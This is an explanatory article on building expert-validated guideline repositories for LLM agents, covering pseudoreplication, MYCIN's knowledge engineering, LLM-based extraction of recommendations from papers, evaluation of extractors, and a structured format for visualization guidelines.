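# Grounding LLM agents in expert-validated guideline repositories

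## What a guideline repository is and what it is meant to fix

A guideline repository is a maintained collection of professional rules and recommendations, such as clinical guidelines or building codes, that people or machines consult while they work. Each entry has a record of its source. Developers now build these repositories for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in several steps. They hope that an agent with access to a profession's rules will make fewer of the mistakes that a trained practitioner would catch.

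One such mistake is miscounting the sample size. Suppose a researcher measures 100 cells from each of three mice and asks an agent to analyse the results. The agent may treat the measurements as 300 independent observations. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and the guideline that prevents it, which comes from the team's open library of written procedures for research agents. The guideline states that the sample size is the number of mice, so n = 3, no matter how many cells are measured from each.

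### Why working code can be wrong

Cells from one mouse share that mouse's genes, age, cage and handling, so the hundredth cell adds a little knowledge about that mouse and almost none about mice in general. The usual formulas don't account for this. The standard error, which measures how uncertain an average is, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. Using 300 for n when it should be 3 makes the standard error ten times too small for the same standard deviation. The standard deviation is also wrong, because it should describe differences between mice.

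Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example in which a researcher measures two rats ten times each, from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent, an error called pseudoreplication, gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the researcher rejects the true hypothesis that the average is 50. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two values, which give an interval of −46.3 to 119.4 and a p-value of 0.287. This second result is too imprecise to be useful, but it correctly reflects how little two rats can show about the population.

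Human scientists often make this mistake, including in large studies. In *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*, Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023) reanalyzed an influential study of gene activity in about 80,000 brain cells from 48 people, half of them with signs of Alzheimer's disease. They found 14,274 genes that seemed to differ between the groups when they counted each cell as a replicate, but only 26 when they counted each person as one. The original researchers had added a patient-level check that cut their list to 1,031 genes, but the number of those genes found in each cell type still correlated almost perfectly with the number of cells of that type. Murphy and colleagues also randomly shuffled the patient labels 100 times, which removed any real difference between the groups, and the cell-level method still found large numbers of genes.

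In each of these analyses, the code runs and produces a p-value and a chart that looks fine. Kassis and colleagues distinguish working code from a defensible analysis. They cite an error analysis of a benchmark for data-driven discovery, in which most of the agents' failures were programs that ran but did the wrong thing. Their mouse example warns of a mistake an agent may make, but they do not report a run in which an agent made it. Language models learn from the published literature, which contains a great deal of pseudoreplication, so they have probably learned some of it.

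### Knowing that and knowing how

An agent could make the mouse error while knowing every relevant fact. A model may well define pseudoreplication correctly when asked, then count cells in a later analysis because nothing prompts it to apply the definition. It lacks a procedure for identifying what the experimenter assigned to treatment, and counting those units, before running a test. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for agents, describes this gap using psychologists' distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how.

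Procedural knowledge comes with conditions, as the mouse rule shows. The sample size, n, is the number of the smallest units that the experimenter can assign to one treatment or another. If the drug goes into the drinking water, that unit is the cage, as Lazic points out, so three mice in one cage give n = 1. If the question concerns only one particular animal, more measurements of it do help. So "count the mice" is a good rule only under certain conditions, though they are common. From here on, "guideline" means a statement of what to do in a given professional situation, together with its conditions and exceptions.

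### How a guideline reaches an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, including computer code, which it can't run on its own. An agent combines the model with a harness, software that supplies instructions, files and tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. At each step the model can take into account only a limited amount of text, called its context window, which has to hold the user's request, the instructions, the work so far and any guidelines. A large repository won't fit, or would crowd out the task, so some method is needed to choose which entries to include.

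Grounding means giving a model outside text at the time of use and requiring its output to be based on that text. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Grounding does not make the source correct, so an answer can be faithful, meaning that the supplied text supports every claim in it, and still be wrong because the text is wrong.

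A skill is a more recent format, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. Unlike the passages that RAG typically retrieves, a skill is a procedure written to be carried out. Jiang and colleagues define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy (what to do), T is the test for when to stop, and R is the interface by which an agent calls the skill. For the mouse rule, C might be "the data contain several measurements per animal", π might be "identify the unit that received the treatment, average within it, run the test on the averages", and T might be "stop when the reported n equals the number of units". R would be little more than a name and a list of inputs. Many real skills don't follow this definition strictly, but it is useful for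 checking what a written rule has left out.

An agent could instead get professional knowledge by searching the open web, where nobody has sorted good practice from bad. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, sampled published animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in 22%; the rest gave too little information to judge. An agent that copied the analysis from one of these studies at random would repeat the error nearly half the time.

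Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, spreads the lesson across the model's internal numbers, where no reader can inspect the rule, trace its source or delete it when experts revise their views. With a repository, an editor can correct an entry and the agent can read the new version the same day.

Finally, an agent can write notes for itself after finishing a task. These notes take little effort to produce, but they record what seemed to work. An agent could therefore record the faulty mouse analysis as a success, because it ran and gave an impressive p-value. A curated skill is one that experts wrote or selected. In early results from SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, curated skills helped agents, while self-written ones slightly hurt them.

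### From MYCIN's rules to plain prose

Programs built around experts' rules, known as expert systems, dominated AI during the 1980s, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). They combined a store of facts and if-then rules with an inference engine, the code that applied the rules to a case. The best known is MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs.

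The chapter *Knowledge Engineering* in the team's 1984 book on the project reproduces a session from ten years earlier in which a user enters a single rule. The user types four conditions: the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered through the gut. The rule's conclusion is that the organism is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts the user for a degree of certainty from 1 to 10, and the user enters 9. It then splits "gram-negative rod" into two conditions, one for the stain and one for the shape, and prints its version of the rule for the user to approve.

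That exchange looks quick, but the work that made it possible was slow. An expert explained the medicine to a knowledge engineer, who turned the explanation into rules, reran old cases to see what had broken, and took the problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until something else failed, and the two repeated the process. The knowledge engineer knew little medicine, and the expert had to learn how the program would use each rule. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on eliciting knowledge through dialogue, credits the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with identifying this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in 1977.

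The bottleneck arose because experts often could not put what they knew into words, and what they did say still had to be translated into formal rules. MYCIN's builders considered bypassing experts by having a program read journal articles, but their parser would have needed simplified transcriptions. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, says that preparing these seemed to take as much intellectual effort as writing the rules directly.

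That chapter also describes problems that resemble those of today's repositories. The team had no tools for reaching a consensus when experts thought in different concepts, so it appointed a "czar" to keep the knowledge base coherent. Each rule carried its author, date, justification and literature citations, now called provenance, but the program could only print these, not reason with them. Success was also hard to measure. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* reports that the infectious disease specialists who judged an early trial disagreed about the best treatment for the test cases, and that the team later ran a blinded comparison with clinicians. MYCIN performed well in its evaluations, but the team never tried it on the wards and retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. Good rules were not enough, because a typical consultation required a physician to type answers to 50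 or 60 questions.

A language model removes the translation step because it can directly read both "the sample size is the number of mice" and the journal article behind that sentence. This deals with knowledge that somebody has already written down, but not with judgement that experts never managed to articulate.

Putting guidelines in a model's context window also gives up a guarantee that expert systems offered. MYCIN's engine applied a rule whenever it was relevant to the question and its conditions held. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* even says that expert systems did not hallucinate (that is, present invented material as fact), provided that their rules were correct and their engine sound. A model given a guideline may skip a step, do things in the wrong order or read only half the instructions, as Kassis and colleagues concede about their own library. Entering a rule now takes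 little work, but making sure that it is right and that the agent follows it still takes a lot.

### The stages a guideline passes through

Between the literature and the agent's action lie six stages, and the mouse rule can go wrong at any of them.

1. Extraction: a person or a model picks the rule out of publications or practice. A careless extractor could take n = 300 from one of the many papers that got it wrong.
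2. Writing down: an author gives the rule a wording, conditions and a source. Leave out the condition about what received the treatment, and the rule misfires for mice that share a cage.
3. Checking: practitioners approve, correct or reject the entry. A hurried reviewer passes the fault on, now with an expert's name attached.
4. Finding: the system picks the entry out for the task at hand. A request to "compare gene activity in treated cells" shares no words with an entry headed "pseudoreplication".
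5. Following: the agent does what the entry requires. This is adherence, and it can fail with the right text in plain view.
6. Updating: maintainers revise or withdraw the entry as the field moves. Murphy and colleagues note that combining cells from different individuals in a way that corrects for technical differences became a common step only after the Alzheimer's study appeared. A guideline from that year would probably lack it.

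Small failure rates compound across the stages. If each of the five stages other than checking goes right 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the agent acts on a sound and current rule about 77% of the time. This leaves out checking, whose job is to catch the other stages' errors. The 95% is invented for illustration, but compounding is why a repository of excellent guidelines can still disappoint.

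Jiang and colleagues describe a similar life cycle for skills, with seven stages from discovery to evaluation and update. Their cycle begins with recurring patterns in the tasks, and none of its stages is a review by practitioners, although refinement can draw on outside feedback. An expert-validated repository adds that review, which is its most expensive part.

### What the evidence has to answer

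The natural way to test whether grounding an agent in guidelines reduces its errors is a paired evaluation, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without the guidelines and nothing else changes. Kassis and colleagues report no such test of their own library as a whole, but they say the answer key should come from published conventions rather than the text of the skill. Otherwise, an agent could score well by repeating what it has just read. The tasks also need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In an earlier experiment of theirs, on files that distilled one expert's public record, every condition scored near the maximum with or without the file, so the results could not show whether the file helped.

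The other question is whether expert curation adds anything beyond more text. If the agent with the mouse guideline does better, the expert's rule may be the reason. But any page about statistics might have prompted the model to consider sample size, in which case a web search or the model's own notes would have worked as well for much less money. Separating these explanations requires comparing expert-checked guidelines with a similar amount of relevant text that no expert has checked. A study that compares guidelines only with no added text can show that grounding works, but not whether experts are worth paying for.

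## Extracting guidelines from professional publications

Clinical guidelines and building codes consist largely of recommendations, so an extractor, whether a person or a language model, mainly has to separate them and keep each one's conditions attached. Research papers mostly report observations, and any advice takes up a few sentences near the end. Extracting guidelines from them is harder because the extractor has to decide whether a finding supports any advice.

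Guidance documents also yield more items per document than research papers do. *An Agentic LLM Pipeline for Structured Adaptation of Clinical AI Literature* describes a chain of six language-model agents that processed 55 documents on clinical AI, including reporting guidelines and tools for evaluating digital health products. The agents extracted 2,386 items, about 43 per document, and sorted them into eight stages of a product's life cycle. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, searched 829 research papers for advice to people who run open-source software projects and found 2,023 candidates, about 2.4 per paper. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have split their texts into items differently.

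### Choosing and screening the corpus

A guideline can enter the repository only if its source is in the corpus, the collection of documents that the extractor reads. Khan and Filkov started with all 7,593 papers that two leading software engineering conferences, ICSE and FSE, published between June 2000 and February 2025. They kept the 829 with "Open Source" or "OSS" in the title or abstract. This filter takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it selects by wording. It excludes a study of Linux developers that uses neither phrase, and it may include a paper on a bug-finding tool just because the tool was tested on open-source programs. Of the 829 papers, 355 (43%) yielded no recommendations.

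The choice of conferences also skewed the result. Of the 1,922 recommendations that passed a first check, 607 concern automated testing and quality assurance, and only 60 concern bringing in new contributors. Yet both struggling projects in Khan and Filkov's case studies were short of contributors. Journals and practitioner venues, which they left out, may have more advice on that problem.

Paywalls also affect what a corpus contains. Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, built a system that extracts laboratory measurements of drugs that make cells destroy particular proteins. They obtained and processed open-access full text for only 70 of the 193 papers behind one existing database and 141 of the 560 behind another. A guideline repository limited to open-access text could miss a profession's standard guidance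 because a publisher charges for it.

Agents have so far done badly at searching for publications themselves. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven research agents against a 2006 review that drew on 19 studies of how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. Each agent ran five times and was asked to find up to 20 such studies from before 2005 in each run. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 53.7% of the 19 on average, though single runs ranged from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9% on average. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of the 60 distinct papers it cited, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. The other five agents invented none.

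Missing papers are harder to catch than invented references, because anyone can look up a reference but only someone who already knows the literature will notice an omission. The 19 studies are one team's selection, and the agents may have found good papers outside it. Still, an agent that misses about half of the 19 shouldn't choose a profession's sources alone.

### Pulling out candidate recommendations

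Khan and Filkov tried four open-weight models with three prompts each. To choose among the twelve combinations, two researchers first read ten papers by hand and found 42 recommendations in six of them. The winner was Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, with a chain-of-thought prompt, which sets out a task as a series of steps. The researchers told the model to:

1. read each sentence and look for commands, requests and instructions;
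2. rewrite the suggestions as concise, unambiguous statements;
3. remove duplicates;
4. rate from 0 to 1 how confident it was that each one would help open-source projects last.

None of these steps mentions conditions, and a request for concise statements could lead the model to drop them. The similarity scores would barely change if it did, because they compare the model's wording and meaning with the researchers' own 42 entries, and deleting "only if each mouse received its own dose" from a long sentence changes few words. Khan and Filkov call the scores weak proxies for quality and use them only to pick a model.

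Another common error is to turn a finding into advice. Even the 42 entries that the researchers wrote by hand seem to contain it. One, from a paper on what attracts newcomers to open-source projects, recommends maintaining a project for longer to increase its age. The paper presumably found that older projects attract more newcomers, but a maintainer can't act on that finding except by waiting. Two more entries from the same paper, to use several programming languages and to pick a popular main one, seem to have the same problem. Because these entries are the answer key, a model can score well by making the same mistake.

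### Measuring what the extractor caught and missed

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall is the share of the items in the source that the extractor found. An extractor that returns only one obvious recommendation may have perfect precision but very low recall, while one that returns every sentence has high recall but low precision. Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when precision (P) and recall (R) are both high.

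Rao and colleagues' starting prompt had a precision of 0.785 and a recall of 0.520 on seven expert-annotated papers, for an F1 of 0.626. They then used three agents to improve it, one to extract records, one to diagnose errors and one to revise the instructions, always holding back one paper for testing. Precision rose to 0.961 and recall to 1.000. One new instruction was to keep signs such as "<" and "~", because without them "less than 10" becomes "10". On 15 papers about another class of drugs, not used in the tuning, F1 was 0.93 under the strictest matching rule. Experts also audited records missing from the existing databases and judged 92 of 100 correct for one drug class and 33 of 40 for the other.

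A model can recover nearly all the expected results and still return many irrelevant ones. When Romanov and colleagues gave seven models an expert's prompt and 18 of the heart-muscle papers, GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected results. It also returned 2.7 extra results for each expected one, so only about a quarter of its output was relevant to the question. The extra results were real data from the papers, but a person would still have to read through them.

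These scores are for extracting measurements, and scores for extracting guidelines would probably be lower, because experts can usually agree on which values a table contains but may disagree about whether a sentence amounts to a recommendation. Khan and Filkov report neither precision nor recall for their full collection, so nobody knows how many recommendations Mixtral missed in the 829 papers.

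### Attaching conditions

Models extract numbers more reliably than the conditions under which those numbers hold. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, the models found the two constants that describe calcium binding in at least 99% of cases, but identified which form of the protein the constants belonged to in only 80.7%. Most of the remaining errors in the drug database were also in contextual fields, such as how long the researchers had treated the cells. In guidelines, this weakness affects the conditions that determine whether the advice applies.

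Experts can help by telling the model which circumstances matter. Romanov and colleagues had each model research the field and write its own extraction prompt, then compared the results on eight papers with those from the expert's prompt. All seven models were less accurate with their own prompts. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell 5.3 percentage points to 90.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 32.5 points after it skipped the web searches it was supposed to do first. Accuracy fell most in identifying the measurement method, by an average of 27.5 points, probably because the expert's prompt explained how to interpret methods in more detail.

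Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KUPAS MASTER*, a report on a commercial platform for capturing practitioners' expertise, give an exact test for lost conditions. Let D(r) be the set of situations in which rule r applies, meaning that its prerequisites hold and its exclusions do not. For a source rule s and an extracted rule e, define

B⁺ = D(e) \ D(s) and B⁻ = D(s) \ D(e).

B⁺ contains the situations that extraction wrongly added, and B⁻ contains the ones it lost. Both should be empty. Suppose the source says to count mice when each mouse received its treatment separately, and the extractor writes "count the mice". B⁺ then includes every experiment in which the mice in a cage shared treated drinking water. An extractor who adds "in neuroscience" because the source was a neuroscience paper puts all other animal research into B⁻. Nobody can list every situation, so a reviewer changes one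 condition at a time and checks whether the rule still gives the right answer.

### Attaching evidence and checking it

Each entry in Khan and Filkov's catalogue lists an action, its stated impact and the evidence for that impact, but has no field for conditions. To fill in the impact and evidence, the researchers gave Mixtral the paper again with a series of yes-or-no questions and asked it to describe whatever it found. They then asked it whether each recommendation was logically consistent and clear. Two annotators answered four of the same questions for a random sample of 100 recommendations.

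| Check | Recommendations that passed | Model's answers that matched the annotators' |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in the paper | 1,922 of 2,023 | not tested |
| Paper states an impact | 1,673 of 1,922 | 98% |
| Paper gives empirical evidence | 1,458 of 1,922 | 87% |
| Logically consistent | 1,901 of 1,922 | 96% |
| Clear and specific | 1,697 of 1,922 | 98% |
| Passed every check | 1,312 of 1,922 (68%) | not tested |

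Mixtral therefore judged all 2,023 candidates that it had written. It had no record of its earlier steps, so it could not favor candidates because it had written them, but Khan and Filkov acknowledge that any systematic bias in how it reads text would affect every step. They also point out that a recommendation can be logically consistent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself, without being effective. No project maintainer judged whether any of the advice would help.

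The clinical AI pipeline's 2,386 items were used to write HOps, a framework of 20 questions for hospitals that develop digital products. Five domain experts assessed the framework, not the items, and gave it 87% endorsement, with 67% agreement at the level of individual questions. These figures don't show whether the items are accurate, because an item that misstates its source could still have contributed to a sensible question.

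Having different models check each other is an inexpensive improvement. Repeated runs of the same model can also help show which answers need human review. Romanov and colleagues asked seven models whether ten papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown pieces of brain tissue) met 23 reporting criteria from published guidelines. Two reviewers with PhD-level training who answered the same questions agreed on 79.1% of them. Where the reviewers agreed, a model that gave the same answer in all five runs matched them 93.2% of the time. This fell to 65.0% when one run differed and 55.2% when two did, so even one differing run is a good reason to have a person check the answer.

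Majority votes across five different models matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of a single model. Different models are less likely to repeat the same mistakes than one model run several times. Agreement among models also exposed errors in the 2006 review, including a wrong conversion factor. These rates exclude the one-fifth of questions on which the reviewers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

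### From a paragraph of findings to a guideline

One sample entry in Khan and Filkov's catalogue shows how these errors combine. Its advice is to consider synchronizing branches before refactorings likely to clash with parallel work. A branch is a separate line of changes to a program, which developers later merge with the others. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. As evidence, the entry cites an analysis of more than 10,000 merges in 30 projects, in which synchronizing first reduced merge conflicts by 41%.

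*Do code refactorings influence the merge effort?* (Oliveira, Neves and colleagues, 2023) reports that 7.1% of 40,248 merges in 28 popular open-source Java projects needed manual edits. When both branches contained refactorings, manual edits were 2.14 times as common as average, which works out at about 15% of merges. They were 1.13 times as common (8%) with fewer than ten refactorings on each side, 2.67 times (19%) with dozens, and 4.08 times (29%) with a hundred or more.

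The 30 projects and the 41% appear nowhere in the paper, and Oliveira and colleagues never tested synchronization. In their discussion, they suggest that managers encourage developers to synchronize with their peers before extensive refactorings, and they propose as future work a tool that might recommend synchronizing branches. The check for invented recommendations cannot detect the unsourced evidence, because it only tests whether the paper mentions the action.

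The catalogue's sample entry on mentoring may have a similar fault. It describes its source as a study of 12 Apache projects, but *Implicit Mentoring* (Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, covers 37.

A sound guideline from the merge study has to keep these qualifications:

- **Amount.** The extra risk is small with fewer than ten refactorings on each side. A rule against all parallel refactoring would forbid a lot of harmless work.
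- **Setting.** The data come from popular open-source Java projects. Company projects and other languages may differ.
- **Association.** Refactorings often arrive mixed with other changes, and something else, such as the sheer size of the changes, could explain both the refactorings and the manual edits.
- **Outcome.** The researchers counted lines that developers added or removed during the merge. They did not measure hours of work.
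- **Untested remedy.** The study supports the existence of a risk. That synchronizing reduces it is the researchers' suggestion.

With these kept, the candidate might read:

> When two branches of a Java project are each likely to contain dozens of refactorings, the team could consider synchronizing them before the refactoring starts. With fewer than ten on each side, the extra risk is small. This advice is based on an association in 40,248 merges from 28 popular open-source projects. The researchers suggested synchronizing but did not test it.

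This entry is longer and less impressive than one that reports a 41% improvement, but an agent can tell when to ignore it, and a reviewer can see how far to rely on it.

### Merging duplicates and recording the source

Different papers often give the same advice in different words. Two of the ten papers Khan and Filkov read by hand recommend helping newcomers get started, and the researchers listed this advice twice. The pipeline handled one paper at a time, so Mixtral removed duplicates only within each paper, and the 1,922 recommendations probably contain many repeats. These waste space in an agent's context window and can make it look as though many studies support one idea.

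Deciding which findings to combine into one guideline takes judgement. *On the Influence of Refactoring Types on Merge Effort* (Oliveira, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, extends the merge study to 91,270 merges in 64 Java projects. It finds particularly strong associations for some types of refactoring, such as moving a class (a unit of code), and advises developers to integrate early and keep branches short-lived. Counting this paper as independent confirmation would overstate the evidence, because the two studies share a measure of effort, a kind of project and most of their team, but discarding it as a duplicate would lose the refactoring types, which make the guideline more specific. A careful editor would keep one entry, add the types as a condition and cite both papers as a single line of research.

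Some rules that look like duplicates actually conflict. The KUPAS MASTER platform compares the situations in which two rules apply. If the situations don't overlap, both rules stay, each with its own conditions. If they overlap and the rules call for incompatible actions, the platform marks a conflict for a person to resolve. If it can't determine whether the situations overlap, it leaves that undecided.

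The last step is to record where the entry came from. The merge example shows that a citation alone is not enough, because a reader would have to search the whole paper to discover that a number is missing. Romanov and colleagues required a supporting quotation with each extracted value so that a person could check it quickly. A guideline also needs a label indicating whether the quoted passage is a result or the researchers' opinion.

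### What publications leave out

Even a perfect extractor can't recover what authors never wrote down. Romanov and colleagues cite research showing that preclinical studies reported, on average, fewer than half of the items on a standard checklist for animal experiments. Experts write down even less of their judgement. For example, a maintenance engineer may diagnose a fault from an odd sound, a recent repair and the current load, but record only which part needed replacing.

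KUPAS MASTER attempts to recover this tacit knowledge, which MYCIN's experts also struggled to put into words. Its inputs are case files, work logs, training materials, recordings and interviews. It draws on the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer asks what the practitioner noticed in a particular incident, which alternatives came up, and what would have changed the decision, instead of asking for general rules. The platform records each case under six headings: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. Boundaries include what the practitioner must not do and when to refer a case to someone else. Language models and other software then convert the cases into reusable entries, such as rules, exceptions, past mistakes and step-by-step skills.

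For a sample of 20 practitioners in fields including accounting, healthcare and emergency management, the platform turned 1,576 files into 13,113 entries. Two interviews with a mediator of workplace injury disputes produced 167 entries. When so little material yields so many entries, it is important to distinguish those the mediator stated from those a model inferred. KUPAS MASTER recommends keeping the two separate and marking the model's explanations as candidates for review.

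Physicians review entries in only one case, an assistant for following up patients with high blood pressure. They do this before the platform turns the entries into skills, but the team does not report how many they approved, corrected or rejected. The assistant's inputs were two published Chinese guidelines and the field definitions of a follow-up dataset, so it is also a poor test of whether the platform can recover unwritten knowledge. In the sample's records for eight practitioners, software had compared and scored 818 candidate entries, but a person had verified only nine, and 331 were waiting.

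The team compared results with and without the entries. A base model, the same model with retrieval from the practitioners' raw files, and the full platform each answered 177 professional questions, and a language model graded the answers on seven criteria. The average scores were 70.63, 79.75 and 89.58 out of 100. Retrieval and the platform drew on the same files, so the platform's lead of almost ten points over retrieval did not come from extra source material. One criterion rewards the use of tools and skills, which favours the platform, but without it the gap is still about 9.3 points.

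The comparison has other weaknesses. Shanghai Kupas Technology, which sells the platform, ran it with Tongji University, and there was no independent human grading of the answers. The platform also ran skills, often produced files and took an average of 57 seconds per answer, compared with 34 for retrieval. Better-organized knowledge may explain the gain, but so may a longer, more structured procedure that a language model rates highly. And because people verified so few entries, we cannot tell from the scores what expert review adds.

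## Writing guidelines in a form that machines can search and people can check

The merge guideline from the extraction stage is a short paragraph of prose. A person can see which sentence gives the advice, which one limits it and which ones describe the evidence, but a search program treats the paragraph as one block of text, so a maintainer can't search for every entry whose advice nobody has tested. Labelled fields make such searches possible and let a reviewer see at once that an entry lists no exceptions.

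Scott Brown (2018) argued in a position paper that collections of visualization guidelines needed much more structure than earlier ones had. Such a collection would serve as a reference, a teaching tool and a record of the field's debates, and automated design tools could use parts of it. A research team has since built a catalogue along these lines that both people and language models can consult. It contains 781 guidelines for designing charts and maps.

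### How experts adapt standard rules

Before choosing a format, the team interviewed 18 people at IEEE VIS 2025, a visualization research conference. Twelve worked in academia, three in industry and three in non-profit or government organizations. Each looked at three real charts: a set of donut charts on the condition of bridges in US states, a line chart of employment, and a shaded map. The charts came from a series in which experts at Datawrapper, a charting software company, suggest improvements.

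The participants first gave their own comments. They then judged Datawrapper's suggestions and explained why a technically sound one might be wrong for that chart. Finally, they described how their advice would change for a novice, a casual reader and a specialist who works with dashboards every day.

The advice often depended on the reader. One participant recommended maps for casual readers but tables for policymakers. Another thought chart type hardly mattered for experts, who would work it out anyway. Some participants reversed standard rules. For example, designers usually avoid showing the same information twice, but one participant said repetition helps readers with low literacy. Participants also rejected several of Datawrapper's suggestions, including an explanatory note that one participant found very confusing.

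These answers shaped the format. Each entry has a field for the context in which it applies, because advice changed with the audience, and a field for exceptions, because a rule and its opposite could both be sound. Each entry also records the source of its advice, partly because of disagreement with Datawrapper's experts.

The interviews lasted only about 15 minutes, and the questions invited people to vary their advice by audience, so the study doesn't show how often experts do this unprompted. But the format only needs to allow for advice that varies by audience, and the interviews included many examples.

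### The parts of an entry

The team defines a guideline g as

g = (id, title, description, L, S, R),

where L is a set of labels, S is an ordered list of sections and R is a set of references. Each label has a category and a value, such as "audience:novice". Each section has a role, a heading and some text. There are eight standard roles: advice, reason, context, exceptions, costs, mistakes, check and fix.

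The catalogue covers only visualization, but the mouse rule fits the same fields:

| Part | Content for the mouse rule |
|---|---|
| Id | count-treated-units |
| Title | Count the units that received the treatment |
| Description | How to choose n when each animal provides several measurements |
| Labels | task:compare-groups, data:repeated-measurements |
| Advice | Set n to the number of the smallest units that the experimenter could assign to different treatments. |
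| Reason | Cells from one mouse share its genes, cage and handling, so they are not independent. |
| Context | An experiment compares treatments and has several measurements per animal. |
| Exceptions | The question concerns only one particular animal. |
| Costs | With few units, the result may be too imprecise to be useful. |
| Mistakes | Entering n = 300 for 100 cells from each of three mice. |
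| Check | Compare the reported n with the number of treated units. |
| Fix | Average the measurements within each unit and rerun the test on the averages. |
| References | Lazic's 2010 paper on pseudoreplication |

The check and fix sections make the entry useful after an analysis as well as before it. An agent reviewing someone else's results could go straight to the check. The formal definition of a skill given earlier has no separate place for reasons, drawbacks or sources, all of which a person needs when deciding whether to trust the entry.

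Each entry is a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, and has its labels and references at the top. An expert can edit it without learning a programming language, and ordinary version-control software can record every change. Authors can also invent labels, so a hospital could add "domain:clinical" without changing the format. But one author may write "audience:elderly" and another "audience:older-adults", and a search for either label will miss entries that use the other.

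### Comparing sections to find conflicts

Labels work for exact searches, but people describe the same situation in different words. The team therefore also gave every section an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. Here each list has 3,072 numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

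sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

With a single embedding for a whole entry, two guidelines about donut charts would probably look alike even if one recommended them and the other advised against them. The team embedded each of the eight sections separately, along with the full entry and an overview made from its title and description. A program can then look for pairs of guidelines, A and B, that address similar situations but give different advice:

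conflict score = sim(context A, context B) − sim(advice A, advice B).

In the published example, both guidelines are for readers who need to look up exact values and compare pairs of them in charts made of points. One recommends putting the main quantity on an axis, so that position shows its value. The other advises against splitting the chart into rows of smaller panels. The contexts have a similarity of 0.87 and the advice 0.46, which gives a score of 0.40. (Subtracting the rounded figures gives 0.41, but the team used the unrounded ones.)

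A designer can follow both pieces of advice, so they barely conflict. The team describes the pair more cautiously, as alternative ways to support the same reading task. The score rises whenever the advice differs, even if it is compatible. It may also miss direct contradictions. "Use red for emphasis" and "do not use red for emphasis" have almost the same words and subject, so their embeddings would probably be close together and the score would be low.

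Comparing one guideline's advice with another's list of mistakes should catch more of those contradictions, but the two entries published for this comparison also agree. One recommends scales from light to dark for ordered values, and the other's list of mistakes includes using different hues as if they had a natural order. The same comparison did reveal a real dispute in an earlier version of the catalogue. One entry recommended rainbow colors on maps because readers can quickly match hues to a legend, while another listed them as a mistake because they create visible bands that hide differences in magnitude.

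The same method can find where one guideline should give way to another. For example, one guideline recommends stacked columns for a small number of dates but lists irregular intervals between dates as an exception. Another recommends area charts when the dates are unevenly spaced. Because the first guideline's exception resembles the second's context, a program that compares exceptions with contexts can suggest linking the two.

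The team warns that a guideline similar to a request may not apply to it. For example, the guideline may discuss the same type of chart but argue against using it. A person or a model therefore needs to examine the matches. Similarity scores could still save an editor a lot of work in finding conflicting guidelines, because 781 guidelines form 304,590 possible pairs, too many for anyone to read. The amount of work saved depends on the share of high-scoring pairs that really conflict, which can't be estimated from one example of each kind of comparison.

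When two guidelines conflict, the team keeps both. For example, red may be good for emphasis but bad for color-blind readers, and the right choice depends on the audience, which the catalogue's editor doesn't know. MYCIN had a "czar" to settle such conflicts, but here the team leaves the decision to the agent or the designer.

### What the catalogue contains

The 781 guidelines came from five kinds of source:

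| Source | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Research on perception and cognition | 366 |
| Practitioners' advice from Datawrapper's blog | 206 |
| A compilation of experiments on how well people read charts | 127 |
| Chartability, a set of accessibility criteria | 50 |
| Talking Charts, a project on how people interpret charts | 32 |

These sources sometimes conflict on what works. *Understanding the Research-Practice Gap in Visualization Design Guidelines* (2023) compared 390 guidelines from sources for practitioners with 235 empirical studies, and found that the evidence often contradicted the guidelines or only partly supported them. In the catalogue, an entry from a blog post looks the same as one from an experiment until a reader opens the references. Labelling each entry by type of source would let an agent tell them apart, but it would not show how strong the evidence is.

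Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a language model, extracted the guidelines by rewriting the source texts to fit the fields. Reviewers can check each entry against its references, but the team makes no claim about the quality of this catalogue. They built it to show that the format could hold very different kinds of knowledge.

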